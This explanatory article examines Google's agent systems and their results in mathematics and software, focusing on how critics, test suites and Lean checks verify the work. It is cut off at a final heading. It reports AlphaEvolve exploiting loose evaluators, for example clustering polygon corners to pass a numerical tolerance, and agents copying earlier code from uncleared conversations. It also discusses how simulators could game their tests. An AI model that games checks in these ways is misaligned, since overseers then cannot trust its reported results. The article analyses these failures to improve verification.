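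Outside users can run Long Proof as well as /teamwork and /boost, although *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* notes that some features for collaboration between mathematicians were still internal in September. Rewrite was not yet available in mid-November. At that time, Google planned to release more patterns over the following weeks.

### Two meanings of "falsifier"

Google uses the word "falsifier" for two different things. In the November announcement, as Cornelißen describes it, a falsifier is a mechanical check such as a test suite or Lean. In Long Proof, it is a language model that argues against a candidate.

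A test suite checks code without relying on any model's opinion, so an agent can't pass it with a convincing explanation. But it checks only what its tests measure. When agents rewrote a video decoder in Rust, their first version reproduced the original's output exactly but was four times slower. It improved only after the agents received a speed target and tools to measure speed.

A critic agent can check things that no existing program can, such as whether a step in a prose argument follows from the one before. But it can approve bad work or reject good work, and it may miss the same errors as the solver. If a model wrongly treats a theorem as true for all matrices when it holds only for symmetric ones, it may use the theorem in a proof and then approve that proof as a reviewer. Lin and colleagues warn that a candidate without objections may simply have faced weak tests.

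Their benchmark of 300 research-level theorems gives some idea of how much the choice of critic matters. They ran Long Proof's underlying system once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Between them, the two runs solved 232 of the problems. The difficulty was choosing the right proof when only one was correct. When the system relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier, it got 194 correct proofs. It got 213 when Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight separate critiques of the Gemini 3.1 Pro proof and the system submitted that proof only if at least five approved it.

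With critiques from a different model, the number of correct proofs thrown away fell from 38 to 19. But some of the gain may come from having eight critiques, since the experiment didn't test eight critiques from Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. The benchmark's grader was also a language model, although it had a correct proof to compare with and agreed with experts more than 90 percent of the time.

A critic can be useful even when it comes from the same model family as the agent it checks. The agent that wrote the false proof from *Viva La Vida* described earlier ran on Gemini, as did one of the two reviewers that found fatal flaws in it. Looking for a mistake is a different task from constructing a proof, and a model with fresh instructions may notice what it missed the first time. It therefore makes sense to use critic agents generously to reject bad ideas.

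Long Proof uses both kinds of check where it can. Its agents may run small programs to test a claim, and only a program that has run counts as computational evidence. Lin and colleagues tested whether running code helps on 222 competitive-programming problems. The system solved 213 by reasoning alone and 218 when it could also compile its programs and try them on sample inputs. The gain was small because reasoning alone left only nine problems unsolved. In research mathematics, the stronger check is Lean, but Long Proof doesn't require it. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* used Lean's kernel to check its whole proof. Without that step, a Long Proof user gets a prose proof that only language models have reviewed.

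### What resembles the earlier systems, and what is new

A test suite or simulator in /teamwork does much the same job as AlphaEvolve's evaluator. Each is a program that determines whether a candidate works and that the agents can't alter. AlphaEvolve needs a score that can guide thousands of small changes, but a /teamwork falsifier may return just a pass or fail. That is enough because agents can also read an error message, look through the code and work out what to change.

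Long Proof has more in common with AI co-scientist. Both generate many ideas, have agents criticize them and carry recurring lessons into later prompts without changing the model. Co-scientist's supervisor, as Google describes it, has much the same job as the Orchestrator. But co-scientist's tournament ranks hypotheses by wins and losses, and the Elo rating doesn't record why a hypothesis lost. Long Proof merges candidates and keeps the reasons attached. This suits a proof, where one gap matters more than how well the rest compares with other candidates.

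Lin and colleagues write that /teamwork extends an earlier design for parallel exploration and repeated checking, developed by some of the same researchers. They mention AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist only as related work, so /teamwork's similarities to those systems don't mean that it descends from either.

The biggest change from AlphaEvolve is who writes the check on the results. An AlphaEvolve user has to write the evaluator or find someone who can. With Rewrite, the programmers who built the original software have already written the check. With the general team, the agents may have to write it themselves. In the operating-system demonstration, the user supplied only a prompt, so any tests had to come from the same team of agents that wrote the code.

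This makes the system much easier to use, but it also creates a new way to fail. Suppose a school asks for a program that schedules exams, and the agents wrongly assume that no pupil takes both music and physics. The Worker's program and the tests both omit that pair, so every check passes, and the Auditor correctly finds no cheating. Someone at the school could spot the mistake in the acceptance criteria at the start, but only if the agents had written the assumption down.

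*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes a system in which researchers write a specification of what a correct program must do, then start independent teams of agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon. The researchers can organize each team however they choose, from a single agent to a hierarchy with specialists for each subroutine. The teams share solutions and dead ends through a wiki and criticize each other's proposals at scheduled conferences. Each team must prove that its algorithm is correct and how many resources it needs to run, and the same independent verifier checks every team's proofs. A conjecture from a conference counts as a result only after it passes this check.

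## Mathematics: results checked by proof

Nearly all of AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics are constructions, such as the 593 spheres in eleven dimensions. Anyone can check a construction by calculation, and its existence proves a bound. Most of the results Google has announced for /teamwork are theorems about every object of some kind, so each needs an argument that someone has to check.

### AlphaEvolve's constructions

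AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of 16 numbers. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

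Methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 or fewer multiplications had existed since the late 1960s, but they assume that a × b equals b × a. This is true of numbers but not generally of matrices, so those methods can't be applied to blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method can be, and when it is used repeatedly on an n×n matrix, the work grows roughly as n<sup>2.79</sup>, compared with n<sup>2.81</sup> for Strassen's. Theorists already knew methods with much smaller exponents, but those are faster only for matrices far too large to occur in practice.

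The check is a finite calculation. Multiplying out the 48 products must give the right coefficient for each of the 4,096 (16 × 16 × 16) combinations of an entry from the first matrix, one from the second and one from the result. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published an equivalent method that doesn't need complex numbers.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of them and beat it in about 20 percent. One of the improvements was on an "autocorrelation inequality". For a function f that is never negative, the problem looks at the convolution f ∗ f, which describes the sum of two independent random numbers if f describes each of them. The score is

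C = ‖f ∗ f‖₂² / (‖f ∗ f‖₁ · ‖f ∗ f‖<sub>∞</sub>)

or in words, the integral of the square of f ∗ f, divided by the product of its integral and its maximum. C can't exceed 1, and it is high when f ∗ f is nearly flat. If f is constant on an interval and zero elsewhere, f ∗ f is a triangle and C is 2/3. AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from 0.8892 to 0.8962. That record is gone too. In March 2026, as Kang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems*, recounts, a team of AI agents took only a few days to beat AlphaEvolve's bound and those of many later papers. The problem was on EinsteinArena, the platform where agents found the 604 spheres, and Together AI counts 11 new records there.

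*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, extended the test to 67 problems in late 2025. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The failures the paper reports are also useful, because AlphaEvolve was very good at finding flaws in the evaluators.

One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances that were equal up to a tiny numerical error. AlphaEvolve got an excellent score by putting many of the corners in almost the same place, but the resulting polygon didn't solve the problem.

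Exact arithmetic closes this kind of loophole, and so does a deliberately pessimistic score. The researchers used such a score for the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can be moved around a right-angled corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checked the sofa's position only at certain moments could miss it cutting through a wall in between. Georgiev and colleagues therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time, and AlphaEvolve then found the best known shape again. A high score from AlphaEvolve is a proof only if the evaluator is this strict, and writing such an evaluator took the mathematicians considerable work.

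### Theorems that can't be scored

A score cannot prove that no fast algorithm solves a particular problem, or prove an upper bound on a kissing number. AlphaEvolve could search for a counterexample, a fast algorithm that does solve the problem, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

AlphaEvolve's users had found a partial way around this by 2025. For one of the 67 problems, which concerns small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction. Deep Think, a version of Gemini for long reasoning, then proved that the construction works in general, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal proofs, translated the proof into Lean. But this process still started from a construction that an evaluator could score. The Long Proof pattern starts from a statement and a set of possible strategies, so it can be used on impossibility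 results and on claims about infinitely many cases.

### The seven results of August 2026

Google (2026) named only four of its seven problems in the announcement of 31 August. Lin and colleagues describe five new results and two case studies, which are most likely the same seven. Google attributes the results to Teamwork with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Lin and colleagues obtained theirs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, before Google had built their system into Teamwork as the Long Proof pattern. Calling these /teamwork results is therefore only loosely correct.

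All five new results are in theoretical computer science. The first is about summarizing a huge set of points in order to find the k-dimensional subspace that fits them best. A strong coreset is a small weighted sample of the points on which every candidate subspace has nearly the same total error as on the full set. In 2025, David Woodruff and Taisuke Yasuda proved that a sample of about k<sup>p/2</sup>/ε<sup>p</sup> points is enough, where ε is the relative error allowed and p, which is above 2, determines how heavily large distances count. *Nearly optimal strong coresets for ℓp subspace approximation* lowers this to about k<sup>p/2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>. With p = 4 and an error of 10 percent, the factor that depends on ε falls from 10,000 to 100. The sampling rule is the same, but the old analysis overestimated how many points survive each round of sampling.

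The second, *The condition-number barrier in sparse least squares*, is an impossibility result. The task is to predict a quantity well from only a few of many variables. Fast algorithms may need more variables than the best solution does, and the number they need grows in proportion to the condition number, which is high when some variables nearly duplicate others. Kyriakos Axiotis and Maxim Sviridenko conjectured in 2021 that no fast algorithm can avoid this growth. The new paper confirms the conjecture for least squares, the standard way to measure prediction error, assuming a version of the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, which concerns the difficulty of a problem on networks.

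The third concerns search engines, which can represent a document by a set of vectors or, with less computation, by a single vector. The single vector must be long enough to approximate a set of m vectors with an error of at most ε. Researchers knew that a length of roughly m<sup>1/ε²</sup> is enough and that at least about m<sup>1/ε</sup> is necessary, ignoring constants in the exponents. For ε = 0.1, these exponents are 100 and 10. The new lower bound has an exponent close to 1/ε², so the long vectors are essentially unavoidable.

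The fourth is about quantization, which saves memory in language models and search indexes by storing each number in a long vector with only a few bits. An earlier method needed a second round of compression to preserve inner products, which measure how similar two vectors are. The new method needs only one round. Its error scales the same way, and the constant in its guarantee is about six times smaller.

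The fifth is about running totals, which turn a list such as 3, 1, 4 into 3, 4, 8. The matrix that computes them can be split into two factors, whose size determines the error of some methods for publishing counts privately. For an n×n matrix, a known split gives a size of about (log n)<sup>3/2</sup>. *A near-optimal lower bound for prefix-matrix factorizations* proves that no split can reduce this by more than a factor of about (log log n)<sup>3/2</sup>, which grows extremely slowly.

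Human authors published all five results as ordinary papers, and Lin and colleagues mention no Lean check for any of them. Readers have to rely on the authors, who know the subject well. Woodruff, for example, co-wrote both the old and the new paper on coresets. This expertise is good protection against errors, but experts also chose the questions, and some had not been open for long. The papers that raised the third, fourth and fifth questions appeared in June, May and July 2026, and the answers followed by August. The oldest of the five questions is the conjecture from 2021.

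### Knuth's cycles

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been stuck for weeks on a problem about round trips, according to AI Beat's *Shock! Shock!*. The problem involves all points (i, j, k) whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, and each arrow raises a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. For m = 3, this gives 27 points and 81 arrows. The question is whether, for every m above 2, the arrows can be divided into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once.

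In about an hour, Anthropic's model Claude found a construction that works for odd m. Knuth wrote the proof himself and published it in early March 2026 as *Claude's Cycles*. A Lean proof made with Claude's help came later.

The case of even m was harder. According to Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, generated a complicated construction, and GPT-5.4 Pro produced a complete proof for it, dated 6 March. Later that month, Keston Aquino-Michaels used several agents to find a much simpler construction and tested it by computer up to m = 2000, where there are eight billion points, but no one had proved that it works for all even m. In May, *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026) gave a Lean proof of the even case by another method and extended the theorem to any number of dimensions.

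Google contributed a second simple construction for even m and written proofs for both simple constructions. The rules for choosing the next arrow are short, but they have exceptions near the edges of the grid, and a proof has to show that these exceptions never split a round trip into several smaller loops. The agents produced a 46-page draft proof for Aquino-Michaels's construction and a 75-page draft for the new one. Google announced that Teamwork had solved "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture", but other people had solved it months before, and the remaining open question was whether the simple constructions work.

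It is less clear what Lean checked. Google says the result was "verified in Lean", but the announcement doesn't give the formal statement. Lin and colleagues call the two texts drafts and don't mention Lean when describing them.

A formalization in *LEAP* (2026), a paper about agents that write formal proofs, shows why the statement matters. Each arrow raises i + j + k by 1, wrapping from m − 1 back to 0. A path that starts in the layer where the sum is 0 and follows one colour of arrows therefore returns to that layer after exactly m steps. The layer has m² points, so the path is a single loop through all m³ points exactly when its returns to the layer form a single loop through all m². For m = 10, this means following 100 points instead of 1,000. The Lean statement in *LEAP* is that the returns form a single loop for one of the three colours, for even m from 10 upwards.

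A proof of that statement would be a large part of the work, but it would still leave the other two colours, the step back to three dimensions, the proof that no arrow has two colours, and the cases m = 4, 6 and 8. Google may have checked much more than that statement, but "verified in Lean" would be accurate in either case.

### The unit distance problem

The other case study is a rediscovery. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the largest number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, more slowly than n<sup>1+δ</sup> for any fixed positive δ.

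According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. A group of mathematicians then checked and simplified the argument. They showed that for some fixed δ > 0, infinitely many sets of n points have at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs.

Lin and colleagues later gave the problem to their system, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access. It wrote a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's solution, taken from algebraic number theory. This is fairly good evidence that the system can find a deep strategy without looking it up. However, the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false. A system asked for a counterexample doesn't have to decide whether to prove or disprove the conjecture, and many mathematicians had spent their time trying to prove it. Lin and colleagues also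 describe the draft as "pursuing" an explicit bound, which is a weaker claim than having proved one.

### Results since September

In September, researchers at Google and outside mathematicians proved the most informative Boolean function conjecture, which can be explained with coins. Suppose someone flips many fair coins and sends you the list of results, but each entry has a 10 percent chance of being switched on the way. You want to use this noisy list to answer one yes-or-no question about the original. If the question is whether the first coin was heads, the noisy list gives you 0.531 bits of information. If it is whether most of the first three coins were heads, you get about 0.457. The conjecture says that no yes-or-no question gives you more information than asking about a single coin. Testing could never settle it, because the list can be any length and the number of possible questions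 grows extremely fast with the length. For this result, the researchers had Lean check the whole proof.

Google's most famous geometric result of the autumn came on 26 November, in *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions*. Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić (2026) proved that any convex solid can be covered by eight smaller copies of itself, all facing the same way. A cube needs all eight, because no such copy can contain two of the cube's corners. Mathematicians had shown in 1999 that 16 copies are always enough, and in 2023 they lowered that number to 14.

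The proof uses an equivalent question about lighting the surface from eight directions. A direction lights a point on the surface if moving from the point in that direction leads into the solid. Any direction and its opposite together light everything except the outline of the solid as seen from that direction, which leaves six directions for the outline. The proof shows that one direction can light any piece of the outline shorter than 2, where length is measured with a ruler adapted to the shape of the solid. An outline shorter than 12 can be cut into six such pieces.

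It remains to find a viewing direction with a short enough outline. Averaged over all directions, the length is at most 12, and it equals 12 only for boxes and slanted boxes, which the authors cover separately. For every other solid the average is below 12, so at least one direction must give an outline below 12. (The full proof needs more care for solids with irregular surfaces.)

The experimental set-up on Gemini 4 Carbon found this argument with little human steering. Agents on the same model wrote the Lean version, which has 13,725 lines in 34 files. 郑 reports that a later revision has 15,025 lines.

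In early December, two other Google systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, proved a conjecture in number theory that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra had made in 1984. It concerns number systems where factorization into primes isn't always unique. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Each such system has a finite "class group" that measures how badly uniqueness fails. The group's 5-torsion consists of the elements whose fifth power is the identity, and its size is 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that its average size is exactly 2 for imaginary quadratic fields, the systems built on the square root of a negative number. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971 but couldn't even show that the average for 5 was finite.

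These last two proofs show what Google's agents could do by the end of 2026, but neither came from a standard run of /teamwork, so a user of the Long Proof pattern shouldn't expect the same results.

### How new the proofs are

Google had several systems for proving theorems before it released the Long Proof pattern. Aletheia, which Google DeepMind (2026) presented in February, already wrote proofs, checked them for flaws and revised them in repeated rounds. It could also report that it had failed, which saved researchers time.

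In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) described AlphaProof Nexus, which resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Its basic version is simpler than a /teamwork team. Several agents work separately on a formal proof, and Lean checks after every change whether the proof still compiles. If it doesn't, the agent can use the error message to find the mistake. The result is much more certain than a prose proof, but the problem has to be written in Lean before the search begins.

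The most similar system is AI co-mathematician, also from May. According to *AI Co-Mathematician*, it runs several lines of work in parallel over long sessions, keeps a record of failed attempts and asks the user to clarify vague goals. It solved 48 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. AI Beat (2026) reports that Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, used it to study whether every finite group can be described in a certain way. The system wrote a proof that every finite group can, but a reviewer agent found a gap in it. Lackenby saw how to fill the gap, and the system finished the proof.

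Google was thus using parallel agents, critics and a memory of failures by May. The Long Proof pattern adds a more elaborate procedure for choosing a strategy and building a long argument from sections. Google has made the pattern available in a general tool. The theorems are respectable specialist results, on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May or the Cohen–Lenstra proof in December.

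### What a Lean check guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file.

Readers should still check a Lean proof for the word "sorry" and for added axioms. An author can write "sorry" in place of a step, and Lean will accept the rest of the file on the assumption that the step is true. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) noted that the files OpenAI released in August, with proofs of ten long-open problems, contained no "sorry". An author can also add axioms. The Lean proof of Knuth's even case from May depends on 14 finite checks for m = 6 and m = 8, which are listed separately from the standard axioms. This is a reasonable way to handle small cases, but readers have to know about it.

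It is harder to check that the formal statement is the intended one. In Hadwiger's problem, the copies must be smaller than the original solid. If the formal version allowed copies of the same size, the theorem would be trivial, because one copy would cover the solid, but Lean would still accept a proof of it. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows from them. For example, any claim about every even prime number above 2 is true, because no such numbers exist.

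Aiger and colleagues deal with this by printing the 18-line formal statement in their paper, so a mathematician can compare it with the original problem without reading the other 13,700 lines. Every announcement of a Lean proof should do the same. Faisal (2026) reported in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* on 5 December that Google had not yet published the Lean code for the Cohen–Lenstra proof, so outsiders couldn't make this comparison.

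Lean also does not check whether a theorem is new. It would have accepted a proof of Knuth's even case in March, in May and again in August. Someone has to read the literature to find out who was first, and agents can miss a paper just as people do. Lean does not measure importance either. A formal proof may be longer only because the agents took a clumsy route. For the five results in theoretical computer science, the specialists who asked the questions are best placed to judge whether the answers matter.

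## Software and computing: results checked by running the code

Unlike a Lean proof, which covers every case, a test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. But running a program can measure things that a proof usually leaves out, such as its speed on a real machine. Speed gains also have to be judged against a baseline, since making code 30 percent faster would be impressive if experts had tuned it for years, but not if it was carelessly written.

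### AlphaEvolve in Google's own systems

Google's data centers use a scheduler, Borg, to assign jobs to machines. If it assigns them badly, a machine can end up with free processor cores but no free memory, and then no new job can use those cores. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve the function that scores how well a job fits a machine. If c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory, the function AlphaEvolve found is

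score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so the function prefers machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free, c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The first machine wins. On the second, the job would have left 18 cores with only 2 gigabytes between them.

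The researchers tested the function in a simulator and then used it in all of Google's data centers, where it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity compared with the rule Google had been using. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because Google measured the gain on real jobs after deployment, and engineers can read the function and see why it works. However, outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

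Another early use of AlphaEvolve was to speed up a kernel in the software that trains Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the size. Novikov and colleagues ran the search on half of the matrix shapes they had collected and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and it shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The two figures are consistent if the kernel had been taking up about 5 percent of the training time.

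AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a core routine in most language models, by 32 percent. It changed a compiler's output, which was already optimized and is hard for people to read. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate with a reference on random inputs. Such tests cannot cover every possible input, but human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all of them.

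*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in Spanner, one of Google's main databases, by 20 percent. Write amplification is the number of bytes a database writes to storage for each byte of new data. If Spanner used to write ten bytes for each new byte, it would now write eight. It writes the same data more than once because it first saves new data in small sorted files and later merges them into larger ones.

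AlphaEvolve achieved this by changing the rules for when to merge files. Merging less often is an easy way to write less, but the database then has to search more files. The announcement has no information on whether reads became slower, so it is hard to know how useful the 20 percent reduction is. According to the same announcement, AlphaEvolve also found new compiler strategies that reduced the storage space taken up by software by nearly 9 percent.

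### Outside users of AlphaEvolve

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius also collected accounts from 16 outside organizations. Google chose these accounts for a product launch, and none describes a failed attempt with AlphaEvolve, so they can't show how often it helps. Some are still specific enough to be useful.

FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to plan routes through its warehouses and improved them by 10.4 percent, saving staff over 15,000 kilometres of travel. The company says its existing routes were already highly optimized. If so, the result is more impressive, because people had already tried to improve the same routes and missed these gains.

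The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest pipelines for training machine-learning models. In three weeks, AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs and doubled the pipeline's throughput while improving the quality of the model. Measuring both mattered because a program can double its speed by skipping half the data, and an evaluator that measured only speed would reward this. Klarna's engineers say that AlphaEvolve found deep changes to the architecture that no engineer would have tried.

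PacBio, which makes machines that read DNA, used AlphaEvolve to improve DeepConsensus, a Google Research model that corrects the machines' reading errors. The improved model led to 30 percent fewer errors than the old one in detecting variants, which are places where someone's DNA differs from a standard reference. PacBio's Aaron Wenger says this might help researchers find disease-causing mutations they couldn't see before, but the measurement didn't test that.

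Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected AlphaEvolve to its supercomputer Frontier. Gemini proposed kernels from Google's cloud, and Frontier compiled each one, ran it on its AMD graphics processors and checked its numerical accuracy. The accuracy check was essential because these kernels mix number formats of different precision, and lower precision usually makes a calculation faster but can make its result wrong. The laboratory does not report how much speed it gained, and its computer scientist Oscar Hernandez Mendoza calls the work "an encouraging first step". The work shows that AlphaEvolve can use hardware outside Google, because users run the evaluator themselves.

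In one account, a laboratory at Old Dominion University had AlphaEvolve search for programs that model how the risk of death rises with age. After about 500 evaluations it arrived at the Kannisto model, a formula from the 1990s, "with no prior knowledge of that literature". That claim is hard to believe, because Gemini's training data probably included descriptions of the formula, even if the evaluator contained no trace of it. The program fits the data equally well either way, but AlphaEvolve may have reproduced a known formula rather than discovered it independently.

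### An operating system for $916.92

All these projects started with working code and a number to improve. AlphaEvolve can change that code extensively, as it did at Klarna, but a person has already decided what the program is for and which part to work on. The operating system that Google presented in May 2026 had no earlier version. The agents had to write the kernel, the memory management, the file system and the drivers for the screen and keyboard, and get them to work together.

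According to mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), the run took half a day and made 15,314 model calls, which would have cost about 6 cents each at Google's list prices. The cost was low partly because the run used Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and partly because only 339 million of the 2.6 billion tokens were new input. Most of the rest was stored text that the models reread, which costs much less. The more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed at the task.

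The main public check was that people could play *Doom*. This is a useful test because a fault in the memory management or the keyboard driver would probably stop the game, but a game uses only some of an operating system's functions. Google Antigravity says the system lacks floating-point arithmetic, complex multi-threading and sandboxing, which keeps one program from interfering with others, among other features. It also says that the code isn't as good as what experienced developers would write. The $916.92 therefore paid for a working demonstration that couldn't replace Linux.

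The demonstration also showed that running code does not reveal whether the agents copied it. They had copied their first complete system from conversations that the developers had forgotten to clear, and it would have run *Doom* just as well as an original one. The copying might have gone unnoticed if the agents had taken longer to finish.

Clearing the old conversations solved only part of the problem. Many small operating systems are available online, and computer science students often write them as projects, so Gemini's training data almost certainly includes several. The developers raised this objection themselves and responded by asking a team of agents to build a version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The agents wrote the training code, trained a neural network from scratch on Google's TPUs, including for a 9×9 board, and made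 an app that lets people play against it.

This is more impressive as engineering, because a training run can fail in many ways without producing an error message. But it doesn't answer the objection very well, since there are public versions of AlphaZero too. Google Antigravity also reports only that the program is playable, not how well it plays. A rating against other programs would have been easy to measure.

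The operating system is weak evidence of how a team of agents would do on a program that nobody has written before, because the agents may have remembered a standard design rather than invented one. For most users this hardly matters, since human programmers reuse standard designs all the time.

### The processor simulator

In August, a team using Gemini 3.7 Flash built a simulator of a RISC-V processor, which had to pass a much stricter test. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions a processor understands. A simple simulator only has to get the results of these instructions right, but this one also had to predict how many clock cycles a program takes, which chip designers need to know before they build a chip.

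Predicting the cycles is hard because the processor executes instructions out of order. Suppose one instruction takes 100 cycles to fetch a number from memory. If the next ten instructions don't use that number, the processor carries them out while it waits. Adding up the times of all the instructions would give far too many cycles, so a simulator has to track which instructions are waiting for which results.

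Google reports that the simulator starts xv6, a small operating system for teaching, and that its cycle counts differ from the hardware's by 0.71 percent. The announcement doesn't specify which programs Google used for this comparison, or whether the agents had seen them. A team could get a low error on familiar programs by storing the right answers. Testing on new programs would rule this out and help reveal errors that offset each other. If a simulator overestimates memory delays and underestimates the delays from wrong branch guesses, the two errors may cancel out on the programs used to tune it, but they usually won't on new programs with a different mix of instructions.

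Testing on new programs doesn't prevent every kind of copying. If the agents could read the reference design's source code, they could translate it and do well on any program. To prevent this, the developers have to let agents compare their cycle counts with the reference design's without letting them open its source code.

Still, this is a much better test than playing *Doom*, because the result is a number that comes from hardware the agents didn't build. It would be better if outsiders had chosen programs the agents had never seen.

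### Code for other people's libraries

The August announcement also reports changes to two open-source libraries. In Eigen, a C++ library for linear algebra, the agents added fast paths that use SIMD instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once. In ParlayHash, which lets many processor cores look up and change stored data at the same time, they doubled the speed of inserting new entries and reduced memory use by 25 percent.

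Both changes are now part of the official versions. The maintainers have to work on the code for years, so they have reason to refuse a change that is fast but hard to understand. Their approval therefore reflects qualities that a benchmark doesn't measure. For Eigen, the approval isn't completely independent, because Google uses the library heavily and its engineers have long contributed to it. Still, anyone can download the old and new versions of both libraries and time them, which makes these results much easier to check than the ones from Google's data centers.

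These changes are also close to what AlphaEvolve does, since the libraries already worked and speed is easy to score, but an AlphaEvolve user has to know which part of the code to mark. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a case where finding that part was most of the work, because the cause of a delay is often in a different file from the one where it shows up. The researchers let the model look for slow spots in Google's Agent Development Kit, which has about 205,000 lines in nearly 800 source files. After 11 hours, one change had cut the time for preparing long sessions by about 40 percent, and another had made the package load 21 percent faster.

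Weale and colleagues' experience with review also applies to /teamwork projects, though they don't present this as one. Even a large test suite doesn't show whether a change is worth having. The project has nearly 17,000 unit tests, and its engineers still rejected four optimizations and accepted two.

Google has also used Gemini 4 Argon on graphs with a trillion edges and on kernels for its TPUs, in work that Google Research links to from the /teamwork announcement. A trillion edges take up about 16 terabytes if each edge is stored as two eight-byte numbers, so a program usually has to divide the graph among many machines, and communication between them can take longer than the calculation. Handling such a graph requires designing a whole system, which suits a team of agents. A TPU kernel is a small piece of code whose output can be checked and whose running time can be measured, and AlphaEvolve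 has been improving TPU kernels since 2025.

### Moving Zircon to Rust

Google wants to move its older C and C++ code to Rust because the Rust compiler rejects many memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, which attackers often exploit. The largest of these projects is Zircon, the kernel of Google's operating system Fuchsia. Cornelißen reports that a quarter of it was already in Rust, and that the roughly 800,000 lines the agents added in two weeks pass all the kernel's unit tests and start on ARM hardware.

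That is about 57,000 lines a day. A person reviewing 400 lines an hour, which is fast for kernel code, would need 2,000 hours to read it all, or about a year of full-time work. Several people could share the review, but it would still take far more effort than running the agents did. Kavukcuoglu wrote at the end of September that the kernel code would go through automated and manual audits and emulator tests before production.

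The audits are necessary because a kernel can pass both public checks, the unit tests and a normal start, and still have many bugs. A unit test usually covers one small part of a program on its own, but kernel bugs often appear only when two processor cores do something in an unlucky order, perhaps once in a billion times. It is also unclear from the reports whether the new kernel is as fast as the old one.

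Rust's guarantees are limited too. The compiler can't detect that a kernel gives a program access to the wrong file, because that isn't a memory error. Kernels also need blocks marked "unsafe", where code can access memory directly without the compiler guaranteeing that the access is sound. A close translation of the C++ original can contain many of these blocks, so judging how much safer Zircon has become would require knowing how much of the new code is inside them.

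A smaller Google project used differential fuzzing, a check that would help here. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the company's security team replaced giflib, an old C library for GIF images, with a Rust version written with AI. Differential fuzzing feeds huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs to the old and new programs and looks for any difference in what they do. The old program's behaviour serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to write one down. This can reveal a missing behaviour that the original programmers never thought to test. The team found that AI translations still need human oversight. Differential fuzzing is also harder for a kernel, whose behaviour depends on timing and hardware, than for a library that turns a file into a picture.

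### The slow video decoder

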